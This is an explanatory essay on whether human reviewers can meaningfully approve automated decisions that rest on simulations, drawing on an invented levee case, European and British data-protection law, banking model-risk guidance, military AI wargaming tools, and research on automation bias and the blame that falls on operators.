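# Can people meaningfully approve automated decisions that rest on simulations?

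## What a person approves when a decision rests on a simulation

A simulation computes how a situation would unfold under stated assumptions. Engineers, health officials and armies have long used simulations to compare courses of action before committing to one. Increasingly, automated systems also make the comparison. They run many simulations, recommend the action that came out best, and give the simulated consequences as the reason. Often a person must then formally approve the action before it takes effect, a step called *ratification*. People disagree about how much ratification is worth when the person giving it did not build the simulation and may have only minutes to look at it.

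Every simulation runs on a *world model*, a representation of how the world responds to actions. Specialists build some world models by hand from equations for water, traffic or disease, and computers learn others from recorded data. Machine-learning researchers usually reserve the term for the learned kind. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) uses it for generative models that learn an environment's dynamics to predict how it will respond to an agent's actions. The wider sense is more useful for questions about approval, because an official looking at a flood map may not know which kind of model produced it.

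A system that supports its advice with a simulation gives both a number and an account of the current facts (how wet the ground is), the dynamics (how rain becomes river flow) and the consequences (how often the town floods). This account is a *proposed world*. Anyone who approves the recommendation acts as if the proposed world were close enough to the real one, whether or not they have looked at it.

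### The levee: an invented example

In a hypothetical case, a river authority operates a dam above a town protected by a levee. Heavy rain is coming. The authority's system simulates 1,000 storms under each of 100 possible schedules for opening the dam gates, a total of 100,000 runs, and picks one schedule. Under that schedule, water overtops the levee in 40 of the 1,000 storms, or 4%. The authority's threshold for evacuation is 5%, so the system recommends running the schedule and leaving the townspeople at home. The recommendation needs a duty officer's approval.

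All those runs depend on a figure for soil wetness, which matters because wet ground absorbs less rain and sends more into the river. The figure came from a gauge that stopped reporting six days ago, and the system kept using the old value. A second gauge is still working and gives a different reading. With that reading, the levee overtops in 90 of the 1,000 runs, or 9%, and the advice reverses.

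The error is in one fact about the present, several steps before the sentence that the officer reads. The computer simulated the storms and applied the threshold correctly.

### Four objects of review

"Checking the recommendation" could mean any of four different jobs, and they call for different people, tools and amounts of time.

The officer might check the *recommended action*, asking whether it follows from the result, respects the rules and serves the authority's goals. For example, the officer could ask whether 5% is the right threshold for a town with a hospital beside the levee, or whether the dam crew can carry out this schedule at night. An experienced officer can do much of this in a few minutes without access to the model, and would notice if the system had recommended staying put at an estimated risk of 14%. But this check would not reveal the silent gauge, because staying put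 is correct under the authority's own rule if the risk really is 4%.

Checking the *simulated result*, the 4% itself, is a different job. The officer needs to see the inputs and when each arrived, and needs a source of information outside the system to compare them with. It also helps a great deal if the officer can rerun the simulation with changed inputs and see whether the decision changes, which is called sensitivity analysis. In the levee case, one rerun with the working gauge is enough to check the result, provided that someone thinks to change soil wetness out of the many possible inputs.

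This job also involves some statistics. If the storms are independent draws, 40 overtoppings in 1,000 fit a true chance of about 2.8% to 5.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level, so the true chance could exceed the threshold even if every gauge works. Choosing among 100 schedules may also bias the figure. If every schedule really carried a 5% risk and each faced its own 1,000 storms, the luckiest would show only 33 or 34 overtoppings by chance. If the system picked its schedule for a low count, that count probably understates the risk, and running the chosen schedule again on fresh storms would correct for this.

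Checking the *model* means asking whether the real river behaves as the simulated one does. Engineers divide this into verification, which checks whether the programmers built and computed the model as specified, and validation, which checks whether it matches the part of reality it represents, for instance the records of past floods. An official body may then accredit the model, which means deciding that it is fit for a stated use. The evidence for that decision covers only a certain range of conditions, the model's *operating envelope*, and a storm larger than any on record may fall outside it. These checks take specialists, data and usually months, so nobody can do them on the night of the storm. They would also have missed the fault in the example, because even an excellent river model returns 4% when someone enters soil conditions that are drier than the real ones.

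How much checking a simulator needs depends on its kind. Oefinger and colleagues point out that safety testing by simulation has traditionally meant running untrusted software inside a trusted simulator, one engineered and validated against physics. A learned simulator can't be assumed trustworthy in this way, so it needs testing as well as the software.

Finally, someone might check the *process that built the model*: who chose the data, who tested the result and on whose behalf, and what the designers decided should happen when a sensor stops reporting. An auditor needs documents for this and the right to question people. The documents must include provenance, the record of where each input, assumption and piece of code came from and who vouches for it. An auditor can find the levee's fault this way well before any storm, either as a rule that lets the system reuse an old reading indefinitely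 or as the lack of any rule for missing readings.

So a reviewer who carefully checked only the action and the model would have approved the levee recommendation, but one who also checked the inputs or the process could have stopped it. Approval forms seldom distinguish these four checks, and a duty officer who signs may believe that someone else has done the ones they skipped.

### Automation bias and how to measure review

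Approval can fail because of what psychologists call *automation bias*, the tendency to favour an automated system's output over contrary information. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice although better information is available, as when the officer approves even though the working gauge's reading is on the next screen. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because they relied on the system to raise an alarm and it didn't, as when the software never flags the silent gauge and the officer never asks about it.

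*Rubber-stamping* is approving without an examination that could have led to refusal. It overlaps with automation bias, but one can occur without the other. An officer may spend an hour on the levee file and still give the computer's figure too much weight. Another may sign a correct recommendation without reading it. If the system is usually right, an officer who signs without reading will have a good record for a long time.

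The choice of numbers for judging a reviewer therefore matters. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer stops. The *override rate* is the share of all recommendations, right or wrong, that the reviewer changes or rejects. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and a reviewer rejects 60, including 20 of the wrong ones. The override rate is 6% and the catch rate is 40%. A colleague who rejected 60 at random would have the same override rate but would stop only about three of the wrong recommendations, a catch rate of about 6%. An organisation can calculate its override rate from its logs. To calculate its catch rate, it has to find out which recommendations were wrong, which may be impossible when a recommendation concerned a flood that never came or a war plan that nobody carried out.

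### Where people approve such decisions now

Epidemics and floods are the most familiar cases. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) notes that public health, transport and economic policy have long relied on simulations. A typical epidemic model divides a population into groups such as susceptible, infected and recovered, and computes how people move between the groups if, say, schools close. Advisers interpret the output, and a minister or health officer approves the measure after seeing projected curves, usually with a band of uncertainty around each. Flood forecasters run a river model on many possible weather forecasts and give an emergency manager a map, or a probability that the water will pass a certain level. In both fields, the person who approves the decision normally gets the model's results through specialists, and the levee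 system in the example now does part of the specialists' work.

Developers of self-driving cars use learned simulators, called world models, to test driving software. As the software steers, the simulator generates video of what the car would see next, the software responds, and at the end the simulator scores the drive for success or safety. Oefinger and colleagues name two research systems, DriveArena and Vista, that already score driving this way, and they warn that the practice is spreading faster than any agreed grounds for trusting the scores. Approval generally comes from the engineers who decide whether a version of the software is good enough to move on. They see a score and very realistic footage, but Oefinger and colleagues point out that a simulator can produce realistic footage and still score the driving wrongly.

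Simulated people are a newer product. A developer has a language model play the members of some population, then asks this synthetic audience how it would react to an advertisement or a housing policy. Luo and colleagues describe a growing commercial market, aimed mostly at short-term marketing and design questions. Proprietary agents that the customer cannot inspect generate something close to a one-off prediction of the audience's response, with little calibration or measurement of uncertainty. Luo and colleagues expect government use to grow slowly and foresee confusion over who has approved what. The developer, the body that commissioned the simulation and the policymaker can each blame the others. By the time the output reaches a rulemaking process, the choice of scenarios and of outcomes to measure is largely hidden.

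Military planning has moved quickest in the past two years, at least in public. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that works with technology companies, chose Scale AI to lead a prototype called Thunderforge, according to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025). The first users were to be planners at the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. The software would run AI wargames of alternative courses of action and help draft plans, which staff officers would review. Scale AI's *Thunderforge AI for American Defense* promises that the agents will work "always under human oversight", but that phrase doesn't specify what the overseer gets to see. The agents also review the planners' work. IEEE Spectrum's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames* describes agents that criticise war plans and flag weaknesses that human planners have overlooked, and reports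 that Indo-Pacific Command tried some of these functions in a tabletop exercise in June 2025.

By October 2026 the technology was in use across both commands, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest item that relays a Breaking Defense report. AI agents now build in hours a simulation scenario that used to take specialists weeks to code. The same item mentions independent testing in which planning teams finished their mission analysis 36% faster, with output at least as good as that of control groups. This result calls for some caution because the item identifies the tester only as a leading defence research organisation, and the 36% figure is also in the title of *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a promotional eBook from the vendor, Scale AI. Even at face value, the result covers speed and output quality but does not include a catch rate.

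GenWar, from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), changes who can run a simulation. The US military's widely used AFSIM combat simulation can take a team of specialists a month or more to set up, as Breaking Defense's *Johns Hopkins is building classified versions of its AI wargaming tools* (2025) explains. With GenWar, a commander tells a chatbot in plain English what to simulate, and a language model turns the description into AFSIM inputs within minutes. To guard against invented inputs, the laboratory relies on AFSIM to reject nonsense, such as an order to land aircraft on the moon. This protects against impossible inputs but not plausible errors, such as relying on a six-day-old soil reading or a wrong guess about an enemy's fuel stocks.

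Johns Hopkins APL's *GenWar Sim* describes a tool for analysts, planners and "even novice users", so its users need not be modellers. They can explore many courses of action and see a physics-based account of how each turns out. A companion system for tabletop exercises supplies AI agents as advisers and enemy leaders. Johns Hopkins APL (2025) announced a GenWar Lab for this work, with a dedicated facility due to open in 2026. Nobody formally ratifies anything in a wargame, and APL staff told Breaking Defense that they are looking for patterns worth human thought rather than "the answer". But James Miller, who directs policy and analysis at APL, also sees wargaming as a tool for choosing weapons to buy and for thinking through the next move during a crisis. In those settings, people can use a simulated outcome to justify a real decision.

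The US Air Force has paid more attention to the record a simulation leaves. *Air Force Completes GE 26 Wargame, Debuts WarMatrix Platform* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the service's WarMatrix platform had its first operational use in a two-week wargame with more than 150 participants, which ended on 27 March 2026. WarMatrix records key decisions with the evidence and analysis behind them, so that people can trace an outcome afterwards. This record should help later reviewers, but it helps the person approving a decision only if they have time to read it first.

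A person asked to approve a plan may well run short of time to examine it. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes COA-GPT, an experimental system for generating courses of action, which its designers hope will cut planning from days or hours to seconds. Commanders still hold the authority to approve. DVIDS's *LANPAC 2026 Panel Emphasizes the Importance of Decision Superiority* (2026) reports that at an army symposium in May 2026, Major General John Cogbill of the 11th Airborne Division called AI a great tool that "cannot replace the command responsibility, the risk acceptance". A commander who receives a plan seconds after asking for it has, in principle, more time left to examine it. But speakers on the same panel also expected the speed of decisions to determine the outcome of future wars,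 which gives commanders a reason to use that time for something other than examining the plan.

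## The view that an equipped human reviewer is a real safeguard

Defenders of human review think an equipped reviewer improves an automated decision, even without being able to build or audit the system behind it. Such a reviewer has the relevant information, knows how to use it, has time to examine the decision and can reject it. Defenders do not claim that a signature alone makes a decision safer.

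Part of the argument is that a duty officer knows things outside the inputs the model's designers chose. The officer may have driven along the river that morning and seen standing water in the fields, or may have heard that the dam crew is two people short. Facts like these matter most in unusual situations, where a model built from past records is also least reliable. The officer also applies a different kind of judgement from the software's, and can refuse a faulty decision before it does harm. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, give this as the practical reason for oversight: people are a fallback when a system fails, and they can spot output that is wrong or discriminatory.

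The other part of the argument is about responsibility, and it would hold even if reviewers caught few errors. A court or a minister can demand reasons from an official who approved a decision, and the person affected has someone to argue with. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) reports that the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber in August 2026 for letting software suspend drivers. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, objected to a computer making decisions "on its own that have major consequences for you".

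Faas and colleagues also relay an account from Sterz and co-authors, in which an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold. The overseer needs a way to intervene (causal power), enough knowledge to recognise a problem (epistemic access), command of their own conduct, which a drunk or exhausted person lacks (self-control), and the motivation to do the job properly (fitting intentions). If the levee officer sees only the figure of 4%, they lack epistemic access, so by this standard the town has no effective overseer that night, even if the officer is sober, conscientious and entitled to reject the schedule.

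### What European and British law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions about a person that rest "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing a loan. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, focuses mainly on the word "solely". In 2017 the EU's data protection authorities, as the Article 29 Working Party, adopted guidelines under which human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if that involvement is meaningful. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data, so a decision is still solely automated if a manager signs every score without reading it.

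There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the first two, the affected person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

The Uber case was a simple application of this rule. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, complaints from 171 French drivers led to the investigation, which covered incidents between 2018 and 2022. Software had suspended accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently closed some when the low ratings persisted. The Dutch authority treated these decisions as fully automated, so it did not have to say how good a human review must be. Uber has appealed.

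It is harder to tell whether a decision is automated when a person signs it but relies on a number produced elsewhere. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed this in its December 2023 SCHUFA ruling (case C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay. The Court held that producing such a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender who receives it "draws strongly" on it. Having someone at the bank sign therefore doesn't necessarily take the agency outside Article 22.

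In February 2025 the Court ruled in case C-203/22 that companies must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. A company that pleads trade secrecy must submit that claim to the competent authority or court. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person affected by the decision how far different personal data would have changed the result, which amounts to a small sensitivity analysis. The right to an explanation belongs to that person, so it does not guarantee one to the reviewer.

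Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, to design them so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias, particularly when the system makes recommendations that people then decide on. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody has said exactly how to do this or who the person is.

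These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

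Britain has loosened its rule on automated decisions and has written the test of human review into statute. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. Organisations may now let software make most significant decisions alone if they provide safeguards, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the regulator's description of the change, from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

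The data protection regulator, the ICO, which became the Information Commission in September 2026, has published a draft reading of that phrase in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM means automated decision-making. Under the draft, a reviewer should apply the ICO's criteria to every decision, so occasional spot checks are not enough. The review has to come before the decision takes effect. Designing the system or typing in its data doesn't count as involvement. A human-resources manager's involvement does count if they review clocking-in data and then decide whether to issue a warning for lateness.

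This guidance is still a draft. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* said a final version was expected that summer. But on 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance on automated decisions as "forthcoming". A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, should follow in 2027.

Sorted by what they test in a reviewer, the requirements are as follows.

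| Rule | Power | Competence | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with the 2017 guidelines | Authority to change the decision | Competence to change it | All the relevant data |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Ability to disregard, override or reverse an output, or to stop the system | Training, a grasp of the system's capacities and limits, awareness of automation bias | Tools and instructions for interpreting the output |
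| UK Articles 22A to 22D, with the 2026 draft guidance | Discretion and authority to alter the decision in time | Training in the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | The data and factors on which the decision rested |

### Whether these tests reach the simulation

None of these tests mentions simulation, and two of the three, the GDPR and the UK rules, would not apply to the levee because they cover decisions about individuals that use their personal data. A gate schedule affects a whole town and depends on rain and soil readings, so neither law requires anything of the duty officer. They also don't cover war plans or most epidemic models.

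Suppose a simulation does concern one person: a bank runs a borrower's finances through 1,000 possible paths for interest rates, finds that the borrower defaults in too many of them, and refuses the loan. Under the British draft, the reviewer should take into account the data and factors on which the decision rested. These certainly include the borrower's income, but it is less clear whether they include the assumed paths for interest rates. The criterion also directs the reviewer to inputs that the system has already used. In the levee case, the officer would look at the six-day-old soil reading and might notice its date, but the criteria don't call for checking a second gauge or rerunning the simulation.

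The SCHUFA reasoning might extend by analogy to the firm that runs the simulation. If the loan officer draws strongly on the simulated default rate, a court could find that the firm has itself made an automated decision. The firm would then owe the borrower whatever safeguards Article 22 requires. This would make the firm answerable without requiring anyone to check the simulation.

The AI Act comes closest. It requires that overseers be able to detect anomalies and malfunctions, and a sensor that has sent no data for six days is an anomaly in the ordinary sense. Article 26 adds that an organisation with control over the input data must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Other articles put duties on developers concerning training data, documentation and accuracy, so the Act also addresses the model and how it was built. But Article 14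 applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", and it doesn't specify what the overseer's screen must show. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. Its list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of water but doesn't name flood defence, so even the levee system might not be covered.

A reviewer could therefore satisfy the British test, and probably the European ones, by examining the recommended action carefully but only part of the simulated result. The law is more definite about the reviewer's power than about what the reviewer sees.

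### Effective challenge in banking

In 2011 two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance known as SR 11-7 on the risk of making decisions with faulty or misused models. Its main idea was "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limits and assumptions and get it changed. Under SR 11-7, effective challenge depends on the challengers' incentives, competence and influence.

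On 17 April 2026 the regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which keeps the idea. Challengers need the expertise to criticise the model and the standing to get changes made, which match the competence and power in the European tests. They also need enough independence to stay objective. The European and British tests in the table do not cover whether the reviewer is independent of the people who built the system or who want its answer.

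Under the guidance, validators should also examine the model's design, assumptions and choice of data. They should compare its outputs with what later happened (outcomes analysis) and keep monitoring it as conditions change. A bank should still validate a model it buys from a vendor who won't reveal the code. The regulators also expect banks to consider whether several models share the same data or assumptions, since one mistake could then affect all of them.

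If the river authority followed this standard, a hydrologist from outside the forecasting team would replay old storms through the system and compare the computed water levels with the recorded ones. The hydrologist would also check what the system does when a gauge stops reporting, and would have the authority to get that behavior changed. This is a real examination of the simulation, but it doesn't ratify any particular decision. Challengers like the hydrologist examine the model over its lifetime, and the officer who approves tonight's schedule is normally someone else. The guidance gives that officer only general advice, such as understanding the model's limitations and supplementing its output with other analysis.

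The standard has little binding force. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the regulators state that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. It also excludes generative and agentic AI because both are new and changing quickly. KPMG (2026) notes that the agencies plan to ask for information about such models. For now, banks would have to rely on their own controls for a simulation whose inputs a language model wrote, like those described earlier in military planning.

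### Call screeners who saw the wrong score

The best field evidence for the view comes from a fault much like the silent gauge. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child abuse and neglect hotline decide whether to "screen in" a report, which means sending someone to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a statistical tool that displays a risk score from 1 to 20, computed from administrative records. If the score for the risk of a child's removal from home was 18 or more, the tool labelled the case a mandatory screen-in, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop it.

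For some time the tool miscalculated scores because database queries returned zeros for certain inputs. A family's history with welfare services, for example, could be left out. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the correct scores and compared them with those shown on screen. They also used decisions from January 2015 to July 2016, before the tool was introduced, to see whether it had changed workers' behaviour. They analysed 11,802 reports after excluding cases in which workers had no discretion.

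The tool changed which cases workers investigated, so they were not simply ignoring the score. Among cases whose recalculated score classed them as mandatory to investigate, the share investigated rose from 58% before the tool to 71% after it. The overall share stayed at around 45%, probably because the county lacked the resources to investigate more.

The workers did not follow the tool blindly either. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those in which the tool had understated the risk, and around 30% of the rest. Social workers then visited the investigated families and opened a case for more than half of those whose risk the tool had understated, compared with 15% of the others. Workers investigated cases that should have been mandatory at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12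 points too low.

Workers did less well with scores that were too high. They dropped 34% of all cases that carried the mandatory label and 43% of those that carried it wrongly. If every wrong label counts as a wrong recommendation, workers caught 43% of these errors. That is better than their general rate of refusal, but more than half of the wrong labels still led to an investigation. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no comparably clear response to overstated risk below the top range of scores.

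The study has several limitations. A displayed score counted as "wrong" if it differed from the tool's own corrected score, which can also misjudge a family. Most of the differences were small. The study was retrospective and not randomised. Some recalculated scores differed partly because the records had changed since the call, though De-Arteaga and colleagues thought this was unlikely to matter much. Nothing in the paper suggests that the workers discovered the glitch. They seem to have weighed the score against what they heard on the phone and read in the files, which was enough to correct many individual decisions.

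De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions were favourable. The workers could look up the correct records in a separate system and had time to do so. They had learned the job before the tool existed, and staff who start with the tool might not do as well. The tool showed only a score. The researchers suggest that displaying the inputs might have exposed the glitch, or persuaded workers to trust the summary and stop opening the files.

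### Power to refuse and ability to notice

Critics of the view point out that a reviewer's legal authority to refuse a recommendation does not show that the reviewer can notice a wrong one. An organisation can prove the authority with a job description and an override button, but it can show the ability only by measuring how often reviewers catch wrong recommendations, which none of the legal tests above requires.

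Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes the ICO's warning that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. Routine agreement is a useful warning sign, but a good system with an excellent reviewer would also produce a low override rate. More recently, the ICO looked at over 30 employers that use automated recruitment tools and found that employers often rely on them without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*.

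Reviewers may also lack the time. Faas and colleagues ran workshops in which participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. The workshops were small and meant to help design better screens, so they don't show what share of errors reviewers catch. Every participant had the authority to call a mark wrong, but that did little to make the task feasible. Some critics go further and argue that oversight laws do harm by making bad systems look legitimate.

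People who hold this view can accept most of this. They never said that power was enough, and the laws also mention competence and information, however vaguely. They would say that the rushed marker and the employer who relies on the tool alone were not equipped to review decisions, and that the remedy is to equip them. They can point to Allegheny County as proof that ordinary staff with no training in statistics can resist a faulty score when they have another way to learn the facts. Accountability may help too, since De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which it reduced automation bias. A right to contest a decision can also add facts, because a driver accused of fraud because of a software result knows where the car was that evening.

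This reply has merit, but it risks making the view impossible to refute. If every reviewer who misses an error can be called badly equipped afterwards, no failure can count against human review. To avoid this, defenders of the view have to say in advance what equipment is enough, and then test whether people who have it catch errors. The Allegheny study suggests that reviewers need independent access to the underlying facts, time to consult them, and experience of deciding without the tool. The legal tests guarantee none of these, although the duties to train reviewers and to consider relevant data come close. Independent access to the facts would also be harder to provide for the levee officer than for the call workers. The officer could use a second gauge to correct the soil reading, but no file contains the true number of storms in which the levee would overtop.

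## The view that human approval becomes a rubber stamp

Critics of human approval think that automation gradually takes away what even well-equipped reviewers need to do their job, and that this loss is greatest where the system works well.

Proponents of this view argue that when a system takes over a decision, people stop making it themselves and lose the skill to judge it. Because the system is usually right, they see few errors and come to expect none, so approval becomes a habit. The organisation still counts the signature as a safeguard, so it adopts systems that it should have improved or rejected. When a bad decision gets through, the person who signed takes the blame.

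### What automation does to the person who monitors it

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the early steps toward rubber-stamp approval in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where computers had taken over routine control and people stayed on to watch for faults. Designers automated whatever they could and left operators an arbitrary collection of tasks, often with little support.

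One of those tasks was to take over in an emergency, which requires skill that fades without practice. Operators learn how a plant behaves by controlling it and seeing what happens, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators, whose skills the next generation would not have. Similarly, the call screeners in Allegheny County had learned to judge reports before the county gave them a risk score.

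People who control a process by hand also keep an up-to-date mental picture of it. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to build that picture. Someone who has to step in quickly has only minimal information. A levee officer who first hears about the storm when the approval form arrives is in that situation.

The other task was monitoring. Laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to watch instead, and then asked who would notice if the alarm failed. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. An automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is out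 of control. The levee software did something similar when it used an old reading in place of the one missing from the silent gauge.

Checking the computer's decisions is even harder. A computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, so nobody can confirm in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the decision looks acceptable. But the plant installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the job, which is why Bainbridge called the monitor's task "impossible". Likewise, the levee officer can't replay 100,000 simulated storms and can at most judge whether 4% sounds about right.

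Bainbridge's paper is a short argument based on other people's studies, and it does not measure how often monitors miss faults. Some of it applies only loosely to approvals. People pay more attention to a form they must answer than to a dial that hardly moves, so the half-hour limit may not matter much to an officer who signs one schedule a night. The loss of practice and the rarity of errors do still matter. If an officer approves one schedule a week and 1% of them are wrong, the officer will see a wrong one about once every two years and may never find out which it was. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

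### How a required reviewer can protect a bad system

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) extends the argument from control rooms to the law. Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings from around the world on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, 14 stress the discretion of the person using the tool, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. The policies rarely cite evidence that people can do what they require, and Green argues that most of the research suggests people can't.

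Some of Green's evidence comes from the field, where London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from the advice of risk-assessment tools, but typically for the worse. They detain defendants who were recommended for release, and are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Green also cites experiments in which people relied on inaccurate predictions and discounted accurate ones. He acknowledges the Allegheny study as evidence on the other side. Nearly all of this work concerns scores, matches and forecasts about individuals. It is a reason to expect that people will also have trouble reviewing simulations, which give them more to check, but it doesn't measure how much trouble.

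Green also argues that ineffective oversight does harm, because it makes a doubtful system look safe enough to use. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about errors, bias and due process, but allowed judges to consider COMPAS in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that the court's worries still apply if it does change sentences.

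This dilemma is slightly oversimplified, because a court could want a score to influence some sentences without deciding any of them. But Green is right that the judge's discretion did not make the tool more accurate. If the court thought the scores were too unreliable to use alone, it needed some evidence that judges could tell accurate scores from inaccurate ones.

Agencies can also present an algorithm as authoritative, then cite human review to deflect criticism of it. Austria's public employment service promoted its algorithm for sorting jobseekers as objective and precise. When critics pointed to its limitations, the service called it only a "second opinion" that staff would review.

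### Who takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest human operator.

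One of her main cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the reactor core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline attributing the accident mainly to human error. The operators had acted sensibly on false information about the plant's condition, as the levee officer does by approving the schedule.

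In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Federal investigators later reported that the software had misclassified the pedestrian, and that Uber's self-driving mode had disabled the car's built-in safety features, including automatic braking.

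The people blamed are sometimes at fault. The Uber driver was looking down shortly before the collision. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief later insisted that the technology had not failed and blamed "a horrible investigation." The three companies behind the system also blamed the investigators. This criticism had merit, because a detective should not treat a match as sufficient grounds for an arrest. But the chief himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time, and Green argues that the leaders who adopted it were more responsible than the detective.

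Elish does not claim that operators always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the manufacturer was held responsible rather than the technicians. Months of inquiry preceded the publicity, and the technicians could not have seen the fault. Her cases are few, and they concern press coverage and public opinion rather than legal liability. They show that operators can be blamed out of proportion to their control, but not how often this happens.

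### Overrides in Poland's job centres

Poland recorded how often officials overrode a system, and researchers studied how those officials worked. From 2014, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles by scoring answers to 24 questions. Eight answers came from data already on file, such as age and length of unemployment, and a counsellor entered the other 16 during an interview. About a third of people ended up in the third profile, which shut them out of most support programmes.

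Counsellors could change the profile that the software proposed, but they did so in 0.58% of cases, according to labour ministry figures cited in Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Yet 49.3% of counsellors had used the option at least once, so many of them knew how it worked.

Counsellors had reasons to leave a profile unchanged. They were supposed to type in a justification for any change, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded every change, which the ministry could then inspect. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* adds that staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a change. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. Interviews lasted an average of 5.2 minutes that December, and in 2015 about 69% took four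 minutes or less, which allows at most 15 seconds for each of the 16 questions.

The ministry could defend the low figure. It had introduced profiling because it thought the old system left too much room for arbitrary decisions, and a tool meant to standardise decisions should produce few exceptions. It had told counsellors they could change a profile if a person's attitude didn't seem to match their answers. But as AlgorithmWatch points out, the ministry wanted the software both to be advisory and to standardise decisions, and those aims conflict.

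The override figure also misses much of what counsellors did. The software's list of obstacles to finding work had no entry for homelessness, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" when the problem was having no address. Some counsellors said they made sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. Staff made decisions like these while entering the data, so they would not be logged as disagreements with the software. Override figures can therefore be low even when staff have considerable influence on the results, though that influence doesn't necessarily amount to review or help the person being profiled.

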